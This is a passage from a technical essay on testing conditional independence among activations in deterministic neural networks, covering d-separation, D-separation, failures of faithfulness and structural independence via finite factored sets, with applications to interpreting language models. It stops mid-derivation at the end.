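The running example has only eight inputs, so we can calculate every probability. For a real network, analysts have to estimate dependence from a sample of prompts. To test whether A and B are dependent without conditioning on anything, they can use a permutation test. They shuffle the values of B across the prompts, which destroys any link with A, and repeat this many times. If A and B are more strongly associated in the original data than in nearly all the shuffled versions, analysts conclude that the two are dependent. To condition on X2, they can shuffle B separately among the prompts with X2 = 0 and those with X2 = 1.

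If the condition C is continuous, however, each value usually occurs only once, so there is nothing to shuffle. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can solve this problem in general. Suppose a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a joint density in which A and B are independent given C. Then it also reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a joint density in which A and B are dependent given C. We could do just as well by ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds for every sample size and requires only C to be continuous.

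*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Let C, A′ and B′ be independent draws from a normal distribution, let D be the thirtieth decimal digit of C, and let A = D + A′ and B = D + B′. A and B have a correlation of about 0.89, and C appears unrelated to either. Yet A and B are independent given C, because C determines D. An analyst who didn't know to check the thirtieth digit would conclude that they were dependent given C.

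The unit z with weights 1, 1.001 and 1.003 is a milder case, because a test that ignores the third decimal place of z would falsely detect a dependence between A and B.

The theorem doesn't cover a language model with a maximum prompt length, because finitely many prompts can produce only finitely many values of C. But in practice, each hidden state in a sample usually still comes from only one prompt.

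Practical tests get around the theorem by assuming that the distribution of A and B changes smoothly with C. Shah and Peters proposed predicting A and B separately from C, then checking whether the two prediction errors are correlated. Their test is reliable if the regressions estimate the average of A and of B for each value of C well enough that the product of their mean squared estimation errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. For n = 10,000 and two equally accurate regressions, this suggests mean squared estimation errors well below 0.01. The test can miss dependences that are not linear or that cancel out across values of C.

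Kernel tests can detect more kinds of dependence, but they often give false positives. He et al. traced these to errors in estimating how A and B depend on C. If analysts knew those relationships exactly, they could construct a valid test that detects any fixed dependence given enough samples. Without that knowledge, making a kernel test more sensitive can also produce more false positives. Network analysts can usually run more prompts, but this helps only if the new prompts produce values of C close to earlier ones.

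### Thousands of activations

The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which form about 8.4 million pairs. If every pair were independent, testing each one at a 5% error rate would still produce about 420,000 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which gives 6 × 10⁻⁹ per pair. A permutation test would need about 168 million shuffles per pair to reach that threshold.

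Learning a whole graph is harder still because each pair of variables has many possible conditions to test. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts with an edge between every two variables and removes an edge whenever it finds a condition that makes the two independent. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, calls the algorithm efficient for sparse graphs but impractical for dense ones. Neural networks are often dense, since many layers connect each unit to every unit in the next layer.

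Researchers have therefore tested small numbers of variables or replaced independence tests with methods that need less computation. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment on twelve units identified with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers recorded the units over a series of responses, intervened on one unit at a time during the first 25 steps, and applied nonlinear conditional independence tests to the results.

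Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoided the problem of conditioning. They disabled a circuit, scored the rest of the model on each prompt, and used a permutation test to check whether these scores were independent of the full model's scores, as they should be if the circuit alone performs the task. Two hard-coded circuits passed, as did one of the four circuits discovered in trained transformers. Passing means only that the test found no dependence. A circuit can also fail partly because of the data, for example if both scores are higher on prompts whose correct answer is a common word.

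Other methods estimate a graph directly. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learned graphs over sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Medium for three reasoning benchmarks. The graphs contained 5–6% of the possible edges and differed between domains. Interventions chosen using the graphs scored 5.654 on a measure of downstream effects, compared with 1.032 for random interventions. This supports the edges in the graphs, but it doesn't establish that pairs of features without an edge are independent.

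In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predicted each activation from earlier ones with a linear regression that sets weak connections to zero. They call the residual "linearization error" rather than noise because the activations are deterministic. On 17 tasks with known circuits, their graphs differed from the correct ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for the best intervention-based method they tested, but their method took a third of the time. Missed edges accounted for 81% of the errors, so a missing edge is weak evidence of independence.

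They also applied the method to GPT-2 Small with 8,551 sentences from linguistics publications. The resulting graph linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to an earlier feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suspect that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. If so, the concepts are correlated inputs, like X1 and X3 when those bits agree 90% of the time.

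## Reading independence off the network's graph

Yin and colleagues estimated a graph from recorded activations, but an analyst who has the network already knows its wiring diagram. If the inputs are independent of each other, every independence that d-separation finds in that diagram is real, so the analyst can skip some of the testing. However, a deterministic network always has other independences that d-separation misses, and some of them make a unit look useless even though the output depends on it.

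### What d-separation guarantees

As noted earlier, two variables are d-separated exactly when they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph, meaning every one that satisfies its Markov condition. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, use this theorem in an algorithm that finds everything d-separated from a given node in time proportional to the number of arrows. (The paper is from 1989. Online copies of several papers on this subject from 1988 to 1998 carry the year 2013.)

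If a deterministic network's inputs are independent, its variables satisfy the conditional independences implied by its graph. The theorem allows conditional probabilities of 0 and 1, which are the only values P(A | X1, X2) takes in the running example.

Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, proved that d-separation never reports a false independence, using only four properties of conditional independence. P, Q and R can be single variables or groups, and each property also holds when we add the same condition throughout:

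- Symmetry: if P is independent of Q, then Q is independent of P.
- Decomposition: if P is independent of the pair (Q, R), then P is independent of Q.
- Weak union: if P is independent of the pair (Q, R), then P is independent of R given Q.
- Contraction: if P is independent of Q, and P is independent of R given Q, then P is independent of the pair (Q, R).

With these properties, we can derive the independence of A and B given X2 from the wiring alone:

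1. X3 is independent of the pair (X1, X2), so by weak union it is independent of X1 given X2.
2. A reads only X1 and X2, so X3 is independent of A given X1 and X2. By contraction with step 1, X3 is independent of the pair (X1, A) given X2, and by decomposition it is independent of A given X2.
3. B reads only X2 and X3, so A is independent of B given X2 and X3. By contraction with step 2, A is independent of the pair (X3, B) given X2, and therefore of B given X2.

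The derivation doesn't use the values of the weights, so changing them can break this independence only by adding a connection from X3 to A or from X1 to B, as in A = ReLU(X1 + X2 + X3 − 2).

The useful information in a wiring diagram is therefore in the arrows it lacks, and many networks lack very few. Suppose that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Two units in the same layer then share all their parents, so we have to condition on the whole previous layer to d-separate them. A unit and its parent are never d-separated. Units further apart are d-separated only if we condition on a whole layer between them. Every d-separation between units in a fully connected network therefore requires conditioning on a full layer, which fixes at least one of the two units and makes their independence trivial.

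### What a single network can add

Geiger and Pearl, in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, concluded that d-separation uncovers more valid independences than any other criterion. This is true when only the graph's arrows are known. But a trained network and its input distribution determine just one of the many distributions that fit the graph, and that distribution may have independences that some of the others lack.

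Some of these extra independences depend on exact probabilities. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) gives an example in which a contestant flips two coins and wins a prize if they match. Arrows run from both coins to the prize, but if both coins are fair, seeing one leaves the chance of winning at 1/2, so the prize is independent of each coin separately. It is not independent of the two together, since they determine it. If the second coin lands heads 60% of the time, the prize is no longer independent of the first coin, because the chance of winning is 60% when the first coin lands heads and 40% when it lands tails.

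Other extra independences arise because the network's units are deterministic. Zhang and colleagues defined d-separation without using probabilities, and their definition helps explain why d-separation misses these independences.

### Changing one node and repairing the others

To test whether u and v are separated given some held nodes, Zhang and colleagues change u, repair any held node this disturbs, and check whether v has changed. Every node has a noise term, which we can call a free term because it has no probabilities attached, and they alter only these terms. The first change may use the free terms only of u and of ancestors with a path of arrows to u that doesn't pass through a held node. A repair may use free terms only at or above a held node that the previous alterations could have affected, again without going through other held nodes.

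The limits on repairs prevent false findings of dependence. In one of the paper's examples, the graph is u → z1 → z2 ← v, and we hold z1 and z2. Changing u disturbs z1 and, through it, z2. Repairing z1 also restores z2, so v doesn't need to change. The rules don't let us change v here because u reaches z2 only through the held node z1.

Zhang and colleagues don't apply their definition to trained networks, so what follows is an inference from it. Suppose that we want to know whether A and B are separated given S, starting from the input (1, 1, 0):

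| Step | X1 | X2 | X3 | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change A by altering X1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair S by altering X3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

S has its original value again, but B has changed from 0 to 1, so A and B are not separated given S. This agrees with d-separation, because S is a collider between them.

The repair used X3 because the running example has free terms only at its inputs. In the full definition, S also has a free term, so we could have repaired S directly by computing it as A + B + 1, which would have left B at 0. A and B would still not be separated, because one sequence that changes B is enough to connect them. In the actual network, every successful repair changes B, because A = 0 and S = 1 require B = 1.

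The extra free terms matter more when we ask whether A and S are separated given all three input bits. Under the full definition, we can change A through its own free term while the inputs stay fixed. S changes with A, so the two are connected. In the actual network, only the inputs have free terms, and we are holding all of them fixed, so neither A nor S can change. This is the automatic independence that holds in every deterministic network. d-separation doesn't capture it because the definition behind it lets A vary independently of its parents.

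The definition also covers all functions that fit the graph, and the proof depends on this. Zhang and colleagues construct functions that carry a change along an open path from u to v. Most nodes on the path copy a neighbour, and a collider keeps its held value only when its two neighbours agree. These functions need not resemble anything in a trained network, so an open path shows only that some network with the same wiring, and a free term at every node, would have a dependence between u and v.

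For a particular network, we could restrict the procedure to the network's actual functions and alter only its inputs. This shows that A and S are independent given the input. However, the result depends only on which values are possible, not on how often they occur, so the procedure would still connect each fair coin to the prize in Shachter's example.

### D-separation

D-separation, with a capital D, extends d-separation to graphs in which some nodes are known to be functions of their parents. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, call a node functional if its probabilities given its parents are always 0 or 1. We don't need to know the function itself, just as we may know that driving age is determined by country without knowing the driving age in any given country. In a trained network, every node except the inputs is functional.

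Verma and Pearl described an early version of the rule in 1988, and Shachter credits D-separation itself to work by Geiger, Verma and Pearl published in 1990. The rule has two steps. First, we find all the nodes that the condition determines. We start with the nodes in the condition and repeatedly add any functional node whose parents have all been found. If we condition on X1, X2 and B in the running example, A is determined because we know both its parents, and S is then determined because we know A and B. Second, we look for open paths as in d-separation, but a determined node now blocks a path, as a node in the condition does, unless it is a collider on that path.

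Shachter also applies this rule to the endpoints of a path and counts a single node as a path. A variable is then D-separated from everything, including itself, exactly when the condition determines it. This is the graphical version of the result that A is independent of itself given X only if X determines A.

D-separation finds that A and S are independent given the three input bits. In the running example, every independence it adds to those from d-separation is empty in this way, because the condition fixes at least one of the two variables. A more informative example adds a fourth independent bit, X4, and a unit T = A + X4. Given X1 and X2, both S and T can still vary, S through X3 (if X2 = 1) and T through X4. They are independent because A, the only thing linking them, is fixed. Because A is not in the condition, d-separation treats the path S ← A → T as open and misses this independence.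 D-separation finds it because X1 and X2 determine A.

Shachter (2013), in *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence*, gives a four-step procedure for testing D-separation. For S and T given X1 and X2, it works as follows:

1. Remove every node that is neither in the question nor an ancestor of a node in the question. Here all the nodes remain, since A, B, X3 and X4 are ancestors of S or T.
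2. Go through the graph from the inputs onwards. For each functional node outside the condition, replace its outgoing arrows with arrows from its parents to its children. Shachter calls this deterministic propagation, and it amounts to substituting the node's formula into the formulas of its children. S now has arrows from X1, X2 and X3, and T has arrows from X1, X2 and X4.
3. Draw a line between any two parents of the same node, then ignore the direction of all arrows.
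4. Check whether every path between the two variables passes through the condition. Every path from S to T now goes through X1 or X2, so they are independent.

Without the second step, the path S – A – T would remain, and the procedure would miss the independence.

The D-separation criterion finds every independence that holds in all distributions where the designated nodes are functions of their parents. In a fully connected network, however, it finds only trivial independences among the units, because a conditioning set determines a unit outside itself only if it includes a full layer. Like d-separation, D-separation also has to allow for every possible function.

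### A duplicate that the output does not read

To see what it leaves out, let us add a unit C = ReLU(A) to the original running example. A is always 0 or 1, so C always equals A. The output is still S = A + B and doesn't take C as an input. The new graph has an arrow from A to C and no arrows out of C.

With fair, independent bits, A and S share 0.561 bits of information. Once we know C, however, we also know A, so learning A tells us nothing more about S:

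I(S; A | C) = 0.

S is independent of A given C, even though S is computed from A and not from C.

Neither rule finds this independence. The arrow from A to S is an open path, and C is not on it. D-separation could block this path if C determined A, but it counts a functional node as determined only when we know its parents, and the parents of A are X1 and X2. The graph shows that A determines C, but not that C determines A. Shachter's procedure also misses the independence, because its second step replaces A → S with arrows from X1 and X2, which leaves the path A – X1 – S not blocked by C.

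A rule that uses only the wiring couldn't do better, because the independence depends on the weights. If C were ReLU(A − 1), it would have the same connections but always be 0. Knowing C would then tell us nothing, so S and A would again share 0.561 bits given C.

Under the full definition, the repair procedure lets us change A from 1 to 0 and then restore C to 1 through its own free term. S has then changed, so A and S are connected. In the actual network, C has no free term, and the only way to restore C is to change A back. The procedure can't end with a new value of A, so S stays the same. The independence holds because A can't vary while C is fixed, regardless of whether A affects S.

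This kind of independence doesn't require an exact copy. The unit z with weights 1, 1.001 and 1.003 also identifies the input, so S is independent of A given z, even though z doesn't feed into the output. Neither rule implies this independence either, because z determines its inputs only for some choices of weights.

### Why no graph can show every independence

Both rules do find that S is independent of C given A, since A lies on every path between them. The duplicate therefore creates a pair of independences:

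- S is independent of A given C.
- S is independent of C given A.

S is not independent of A and C together, since S and A share 0.561 bits. The intersection axiom, which would imply that independence, therefore fails here.

Shachter notes that the axiom is not true in general and requires a further assumption, such as that every combination of values has a positive probability. The joint distribution of A and C shows why:

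| | C = 0 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| A = 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The independence of S and A given C means that S has the same distribution in every possible cell of a column. The independence of S and C given A means the same for the cells of a row. Only two cells can occur here, and they share neither a row nor a column, so both independences hold even though S is 0 with probability 5/6 in one cell and never in the other. If C occasionally differed from A at random, all four cells would occur, and we could get from any cell to any other by moving along rows and columns. Both independences could then hold only if S had the same distribution in all four cells, which it does not.

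d-separation, by contrast, obeys the intersection axiom in every graph. Suppose that some graph showed exactly the independences of our network. S and A are dependent, so an open path must connect them when we condition on nothing, and such a path contains no colliders. Conditioning on C has to block this path, so C must lie on it. But the part of the path from S to C doesn't contain A, so conditioning on A can't block that part. S and C would then be connected given A, which contradicts their independence. Extra nodes or hidden common causes don't help, because the argument applies to any directed acyclic graph.

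Therefore, no graph can be both Markov and faithful for this network. If the inputs are independent, the wiring diagram satisfies the Markov condition, so it is not faithful.

The same problem arises without the duplicate. In the running example, S is independent of the three input bits given A and B, because A and B form a full layer. S is also independent of A and B given the input bits, because the input bits determine every other node. If the intersection axiom held, S would be independent of the input bits, A and B taken together, which is false because they determine S. The argument about paths also works for groups of nodes, so the running example has no faithful graph, and neither does any other deterministic network with a hidden layer and an output that varies. In these networks, faithfulness fails for all weights that let the output vary, not only for those that produce the special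 cancellations described earlier.

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) make the general argument in *Factored Space Models*, using a list of numbers X, their average Y, and a noisy measurement Z of the average. Z is independent of X given Y, because only the average affects the measurement. Y is independent of Z given X, because X determines the average. But Z is not independent of X and Y together. They conclude that deterministic relationships generally rule out a graph that is both Markov and faithful, and propose structural independence as an alternative, which the next section explains.

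They also write that even D-separation doesn't cover this example, which is incorrect under Shachter's definition. X determines Y, so Y can't be the endpoint of an open path, and D-separation implies that Y and Z are independent given X. The duplicated unit is a better counterexample because the relationship that D-separation misses runs backwards, from C to A. Their conclusion about ordinary d-separation still holds.

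Methods that assume positive probabilities or faithfulness can therefore fail on networks. Chen and Darwiche point out that many methods for calculating causal effects from observational data assume every combination of values can occur, and that functional dependencies may contradict this assumption. Algorithms that learn a graph from independence tests have a similar problem. Given only A, C and S, the PC algorithm would remove the edge between S and A because they are independent given C, and the edge between S and C because they are independent given A. This would leave S unconnected to A and C, even though it depends on both.

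### Independence does not mean that a unit is unused

Suppose an analyst wants to simplify the network by deleting every unit that provides no information about the output once the other units are known. S is independent of A given B and C, so A qualifies for deletion. But if we replace A with 0 in the formula for the output, S becomes B, which is wrong for inputs 110 and 111, a quarter of all cases. C also qualifies, because S is independent of C given A and B, but deleting C does not change the output.

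No statistical test based only on the values of A, C and the output can tell these cases apart, however many inputs the analyst records, because A and C have the same value for every input. Either unit works equally well for predicting S, but they aren't interchangeable inside the network, which computes S from A.

In a transformer, this problem can affect much more than a single unit. Where the injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues applies, the last-token state after a block identifies the whole prompt, so given that state's exact value, the output is independent of all the other tokens' rows. Yet the next block's attention reads those rows, and replacing them with zeros could change the output completely. The independence holds because the last row contains enough information to work out the others, which doesn't mean the network could do without them.

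The wiring diagram shows that C is unused, because no path of arrows leads from C to S. But most units in a trained network have some path to the output. To find out whether such a unit matters, we have to change its value while holding fixed the other units that feed directly into the output. Raising A from 0 to 1 in this way increases S by 1 for every input, while changing C has no effect.

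## Independence that holds for all input frequencies

A wiring diagram misses some independences that depend on exactly how often each input occurs, and others that follow from what the units compute. To see the difference, let D = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. The running example can compute D with one more unit, ReLU(X1 + X2 − 2A).

This is Shachter's coin example, except that the prize is now given when the coins differ. D is independent of X1 if X2 is 1 in half of inputs, however often X1 is 1. With the same weights, if X2 is instead 1 in 60% of inputs and X1 is 1 in half, D and X1 have 0.029 bits of mutual information.

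By contrast, A is independent of X3 however often each bit is 1, as long as the bits are independent of each other. The same is true of A and B given X2. When an analyst finds an independence in one dataset, it matters which kind it is, because only this second kind is sure to hold when the frequencies change.

### Which combinations of values are possible

We could ignore frequencies and use Dawid's variation independence, defined earlier. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* gives an equivalent definition that is easy to check. For each value of C, every possible value of A must occur with every possible value of B. The possible pairs then fill a complete rectangle in a table of A against B.

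A and S fail this test because S cannot be 0 when A = 1 and cannot be 2 when A = 0. If every input has some chance of occurring, a missing combination of values proves that two variables are dependent. Each value has a positive probability, so the product of their probabilities is positive, but their joint probability is zero.

A complete rectangle proves much less, as this table shows:

| Pair | Condition | All combinations possible? | Independent if the bits are fair? | Independent for all frequencies of the bits? |
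|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and S | None | No | No | No |
| A and B | None | Yes | No | No |
| D and X1 | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| A and B | X2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Variation independence obeys the four properties we used to derive the independence of A and B given X2. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) notes that it also obeys a stronger rule, which ordinary independence satisfies only under further assumptions. Let Z and W be functions of Y. If X is independent of Y given Z, and also given W, then X is independent of Y given the information that Z and W have in common. This rule avoids the error that the intersection axiom leads to with a duplicated unit, because a unit and its copy have all their information in common and the rule still conditions on that information.

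Missing combinations also occur in trained networks, at least approximately. *Neuron Dependency Graphs* treats each neuron as on or off and draws an arrow for every approximate logical implication between neurons. Here, "if P is on, then Q is on" means that P is almost never on while Q is off. The implications in the training data generalized well to the test data. However, because they only have to hold almost always, they can depend on input frequencies. If X3 is 1 in 99% of inputs, B is on in 99% of the cases where A is on. The graph could then contain an arrow from A to B, even though all four combinations of A and B are possible.

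### Histories

Structural independence is still defined with probabilities, but allows them to vary. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) replaced the causal graph with a set of basic factors whose values combine freely to give all possible outcomes. In the running example, the factors are the three bits and the outcomes are the eight inputs. An independence is structural if it holds for every distribution in which the factors are independent. In 2024, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues developed this idea into the factored space models from the previous section, where any function of the factors can be a variable.

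We can't check infinitely many distributions one at a time, but we can calculate a history for each variable and compare them. Suppose that a condition leaves some set of possible inputs. The history of A is the smallest set of factors that meets two requirements:

- Among the remaining inputs, these factors fix A.
- Every remaining setting of these factors occurs with every remaining setting of the other factors.

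The second requirement is the rectangle condition. It says that the two groups of factors are variation independent among the remaining inputs.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) gives an example that shows why we need the rectangle condition. Suppose we condition on D = 0, so that X1 and X2 are equal. Factor 1 determines X1, and factor 2 determines X2. The sets {1} and {2} don't overlap, but X1 and X2 are dependent. The rectangle condition rules out these sets as histories because X1 = 0 now occurs only with X2 = 0, and X1 = 1 only with X2 = 1. We have to keep the two factors together, so X1 and X2 both have the history {1, 2}.

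Here are the histories of A and B under several conditions:

| Condition | Remaining inputs | History of A | History of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All eight | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| X2 = 0 | 000, 001, 100, 101 | Empty | Empty |
| X2 = 1 | 010, 011, 110, 111 | {1} | {3} |
| S = 0 | 000, 001, 010, 100, 101 | Empty | Empty |
| S = 1 | 011, 110 | {1, 3} | {1, 3} |
| S = 2 | 111 | Empty | Empty |

If X2 = 1, A equals X1 and B equals X3, and each remaining value of X1 can occur with each remaining value of X3. If S = 1, factor 1 alone still determines A, but X1 and X3 must take opposite values. The rectangle condition therefore adds factor 3 to the history of A and factor 1 to the history of B.

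Two variables are structurally independent given C if their histories share no factor for any value of C. A and B are therefore structurally independent given X2. They are not structurally independent given S, because their histories overlap when S = 1. They are also not structurally independent without conditioning, because both histories contain factor 2.

### Why disjoint histories are equivalent to independence

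The main theorem states that these two claims are equivalent:

- For every value c, H(A | C = c) ∩ H(B | C = c) = ∅, where H stands for the history.
- A and B are independent given C in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

One direction follows from the rectangle condition. If the factors are independent, the probability of an input is a product with one term per factor, which we can split into the terms for A's history and the terms for all the other factors. The remaining inputs are also a product of two sets, so the two groups of factors are independent. A depends only on the first group and B only on the second, so A and B are independent too.

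The other direction says that if two histories overlap, some distribution makes the variables dependent. Mayer's proof starts by changing the frequency of one factor. Let P and Q be two distributions that differ only in how often X2 is 1, and let R be their average. If A and B were independent in all three, a short calculation would give

[P(A = 1) − Q(A = 1)] × [P(B = 1) − Q(B = 1)] = 0.

Changing the frequency of X2 could then shift the probability of A or that of B, but not both. If the other two bits are fair, raising the frequency of X2 = 1 from 50% to 90% raises the probabilities of A = 1 and B = 1 from 0.25 to 0.45 each. The product of the two increases is 0.04, so A and B must be dependent in at least one of the three distributions. Mayer proved that whenever two histories share a factor, some change to that factor's frequencies shifts the probabilities of both variables.

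D and X1 share factor 1, so their independence isn't structural. If X1 is 1 with probability p and X2 is 1 with probability q, then

P(D = 1) = q + p(1 − 2q).

Changing p changes the probability that X1 = 1, and it also changes the probability that D = 1 unless q = 1/2. If both values of X1 can occur, D and X1 are independent only when q = 1/2, which is a single line in the square of possible values of p and q.

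Mayer showed that an independence that is not structural is always rare in this sense. Every distribution where it holds has others arbitrarily close to it where it fails, and if it fails for one distribution, it also fails for all sufficiently similar ones. A finite network has only finitely many groups of units to compare, so for most frequencies, every independence that holds among its units is structural. This is a workable substitute for faithfulness, which deterministic networks violate whatever the frequencies are.

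However, a rare exception can be hard to distinguish from nearby input frequencies. If q is 0.51 and X1 is fair, D and X1 are dependent but share only 0.0003 bits. A standard test at the 5% level would need about 10,000 inputs to have an even chance of detecting the dependence.

### What histories find that the wiring does not

Structural independence generalizes d-separation. For any directed acyclic graph, we can choose factors and functions so that the two agree on all the nodes. But when we know the functions, histories can reveal more independences than either graphical rule.

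The duplicate C = ReLU(A) from the previous section is a simple case. Given C, the history of A is empty, so S is structurally independent of A. Neither graphical rule detects this independence.

An empty history means that the condition fixes the variable's value. If one of the two histories is empty for every value of the condition, the independence is automatic. This happens for the duplicate and whenever we condition on the whole input. For A and B given X2, both histories are nonempty when X2 = 1, so their independence is not automatic.

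Histories can also find independences with content that the wiring hides. Let us add two units to the running example:

R = ReLU(X3 − X2)
E = X1 + R

X2 now determines whether X3 affects E or B. If X2 = 1, R is 0, so E equals X1 and B equals X3. If X2 = 0, E equals X1 + X3 and B is 0. The histories of E and B are {1} and {3} in the first case, and {1, 3} and empty in the second. They are disjoint in both cases, so E and B are independent given X2 for all frequencies of the bits, even though both depend on X3. Neither graphical rule identifies this independence, because the wiring diagram contains the open path E ← R ← X3 → B and X2 determines none of the nodes on it.

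Structural independence is also easier to check for groups of units. If A's history is disjoint from the history of each unit in a group, A is structurally independent of the whole group, because the group's history is the union of its members' histories. Independence at particular input frequencies doesn't always extend to groups this way. With fair bits, for example, D is independent of X1 and of X2 separately, but not of the two together.

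Garrabrant originally wanted to infer which variables come first in time, taking a smaller history to suggest an earlier variable. Suppose we observe only X1 and D, and that X1 and X2 are each 1 in 60% of inputs. X1 XOR D equals X2, so it is independent of X1. If this independence is structural, X1's history must be part of D's, because X1 can be computed from D and X1 XOR D, and X1 XOR D shares none of X1's history. X1 XOR D is not independent of D, so nothing suggests the reverse. But if both bits were fair, X1 XOR D would also be independent of D, and the same reasoning would wrongly place D's history inside X1's.

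In a trained network, histories tell us less about the order in which variables are computed. A, D and C, which is a duplicate of A, all have the history {1, 2}, although the network computes C and D from A. Mayer proved that if every variable has a noise term that it depends on, then a variable whose history lies inside another's is an ancestor of that other variable in the graph. This result doesn't cover deterministic networks, because their inner units have no noise terms.

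### Continuous inputs

Garrabrant's theorem covers finite sets. Mayer extended it to infinitely many factors and to factors with continuous values, such as pixel intensities. In these cases, a single value of the condition may have probability zero, so we can't calculate a history separately for each value. Mayer instead defines all the histories together, as a set of factors that can change with the condition's value, and ignores differences that have probability zero.

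The rectangle condition is also no longer enough. In Mayer's counterexample, each of two independent factors consists of a random number between 0 and 1 and a random label, 1 or 2. The condition has two coordinates, a and b. For each value of the condition in the relevant region, four inputs remain:

- The first factor is either a with label 1 or a + b/4 with label 2.
- The second factor is either b with label 1 or b + a/4 with label 2.

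Both options for the first factor can occur with both options for the second, so the four inputs form a rectangle. In a finite example, this would make the two labels independent given the condition, but here they are slightly dependent. When both labels are 2, the formulas map a small region of values of a and b to a region with only 15/16 of its area, so that case is 15/16 as likely as each of the other three. Each label is 1 with probability 0.508. If the labels were independent, both would be 1 with probability 0.258, but the actual probability is 0.254.

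Mayer therefore replaces the rectangle condition and instead requires the factors in the history to be independent of the other factors given what is conditioned on. It is enough to check this for one distribution in which the factors are independent, because the result then holds for all other such distributions that assign probability zero to the same events.

### Histories in trained networks

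The theory requires input factors that are independent of each other. Some networks have them by design, such as the many image generators that turn a list of independent random numbers into a picture. Researchers can also create independent factors by filling each blank in a prompt template at random, as long as the choice for one blank doesn't limit the choice for another. For example, the factors are not independent if two blanks must contain different names.

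The words of ordinary text are not independent, but we can sometimes fix this by adding hidden factors. In the earlier example, where a topic made X1 and X3 agree in 90% of inputs, we can use four factors: X2, the topic, and separate random errors for X1 and X3. Given X2 = 1, the histories of A and B both contain the topic. If we also condition on the topic, each history contains only its own error, so the two are disjoint. This works only if the analyst knows about the topic.

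We can get independent factors for any text by generating it one token at a time and using a fresh random number to choose each token. This isn't much help, because the first number affects the first token, which can affect every later token, so the history of almost every token contains the first factor. Mayer expects the theory to extend to inputs with known conditional independences, such as a sequence in which each item depends only on the previous one, but leaves the proof to future work.

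Even with independent tokens, histories in a language model overlap heavily. Each layer of attention can read all earlier positions, so an activation late in the text may depend on almost every token before it. Where the injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues applies, changing any token changes the last-token state, so the history of that state is the entire prompt. A single number in the state might not depend on every token, but this is hard to prove. We can show that a token belongs in the number's history by finding two prompts that differ only in that token and produce different values, but to exclude the token we would have to show that changing it makes no difference in any context.

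Conditioning could in principle separate the histories, as X2 does in the running example. For A and B to have nonempty, disjoint histories, the factors must split into two groups that both still vary, with every remaining setting of one group occurring with every remaining setting of the other. Only 25 of the 255 nonempty sets of three-bit inputs split in this way. With four bits, fewer than 3% of sets do, and with five bits, fewer than 0.01%. A trained network need not produce typical sets, and conditioning on a single factor, such as X2 = 1, always leaves a set that splits if at least two other factors can vary. Conditions that mix many factors are less promising. For the unit z with equal weights, z = 2 leaves the inputs 011, 101 and 110, which don't split. With weights 1, 1.001 and 1.003, every value of z leaves only one input, so all histories are empty. In a large network, conditioning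 on a late activation will often either leave the histories overlapping or make them empty, in which case the independence is automatic.

A factor is also either in a variable's history or not, however small its effect. If we add 0.001 × X3 to the sum inside A, factor 3 enters A's history. Given X2 = 1, A then equals X1 + 0.001 × X3, so its exact value also reveals B. Rounding A to two decimal places removes factor 3 from the history again.

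To measure how much each factor matters, we can use an interaction decomposition, which writes a function as a sum of terms for single factors, pairs of factors and so on. If the bits are fair, the decompositions of A and D are

A = 1/4 + ½(X1 − ½) + ½(X2 − ½) + (X1 − ½)(X2 − ½)
D = 1/2 − 2(X1 − ½)(X2 − ½).

Each of the last three terms in A accounts for a third of its variance. D has only a term for the pair, so it is independent of each bit separately. If X2 is 1 in 60% of inputs, centring X2 on 0.6 adds the term −0.2(X1 − ½) to D, which makes D depend on X1. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings* (2024) uses such decompositions to show how probabilistic structure in the data appears as linear patterns in a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs. This connects independence to trained networks without the need to calculate histories.

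Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues mention interpretability as an interest but don't develop it. Later work has mostly extended the mathematics, though some people have raised questions closer to machine learning. GreaterWrong's list of forum posts, *finite factored sets*, includes a 2023 question by David Reber about causal representation learning, which tries to find causal variables in raw data such as images. In a 2022 post on the same list, Chris van Merwijk asked what would correspond to an intervention in this theory. Analysts of trained networks also need an answer, because a unit and its unused duplicate have the same history under every condition.

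## Conditioning on a feature instead of an exact activation

The exact value of a late activation often identifies the input, and conditioning on it then makes every independence claim automatically true. But explanations of networks usually refer to features that many inputs share, such as "the subject of this sentence is plural", rather than exact values. Let H be an activation or a group of activations, and let T be a feature computed from H. Many values of H give the same T, so knowing T does not identify the input, and a claim that two quantities are independent given T can be false.

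Researchers usually want to claim that a feature T screens off a layer's activation H from the output Y, which means that Y is independent of H given T. For example, if the feature "the subject is plural" screens off a layer from the choice between "is" and "are", someone who knows the feature's value can ignore the rest of the layer when predicting that choice.

### When a feature screens off a layer

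Suppose that H is a full layer, so that Y is a function of H. Writing Ent for entropy, we have

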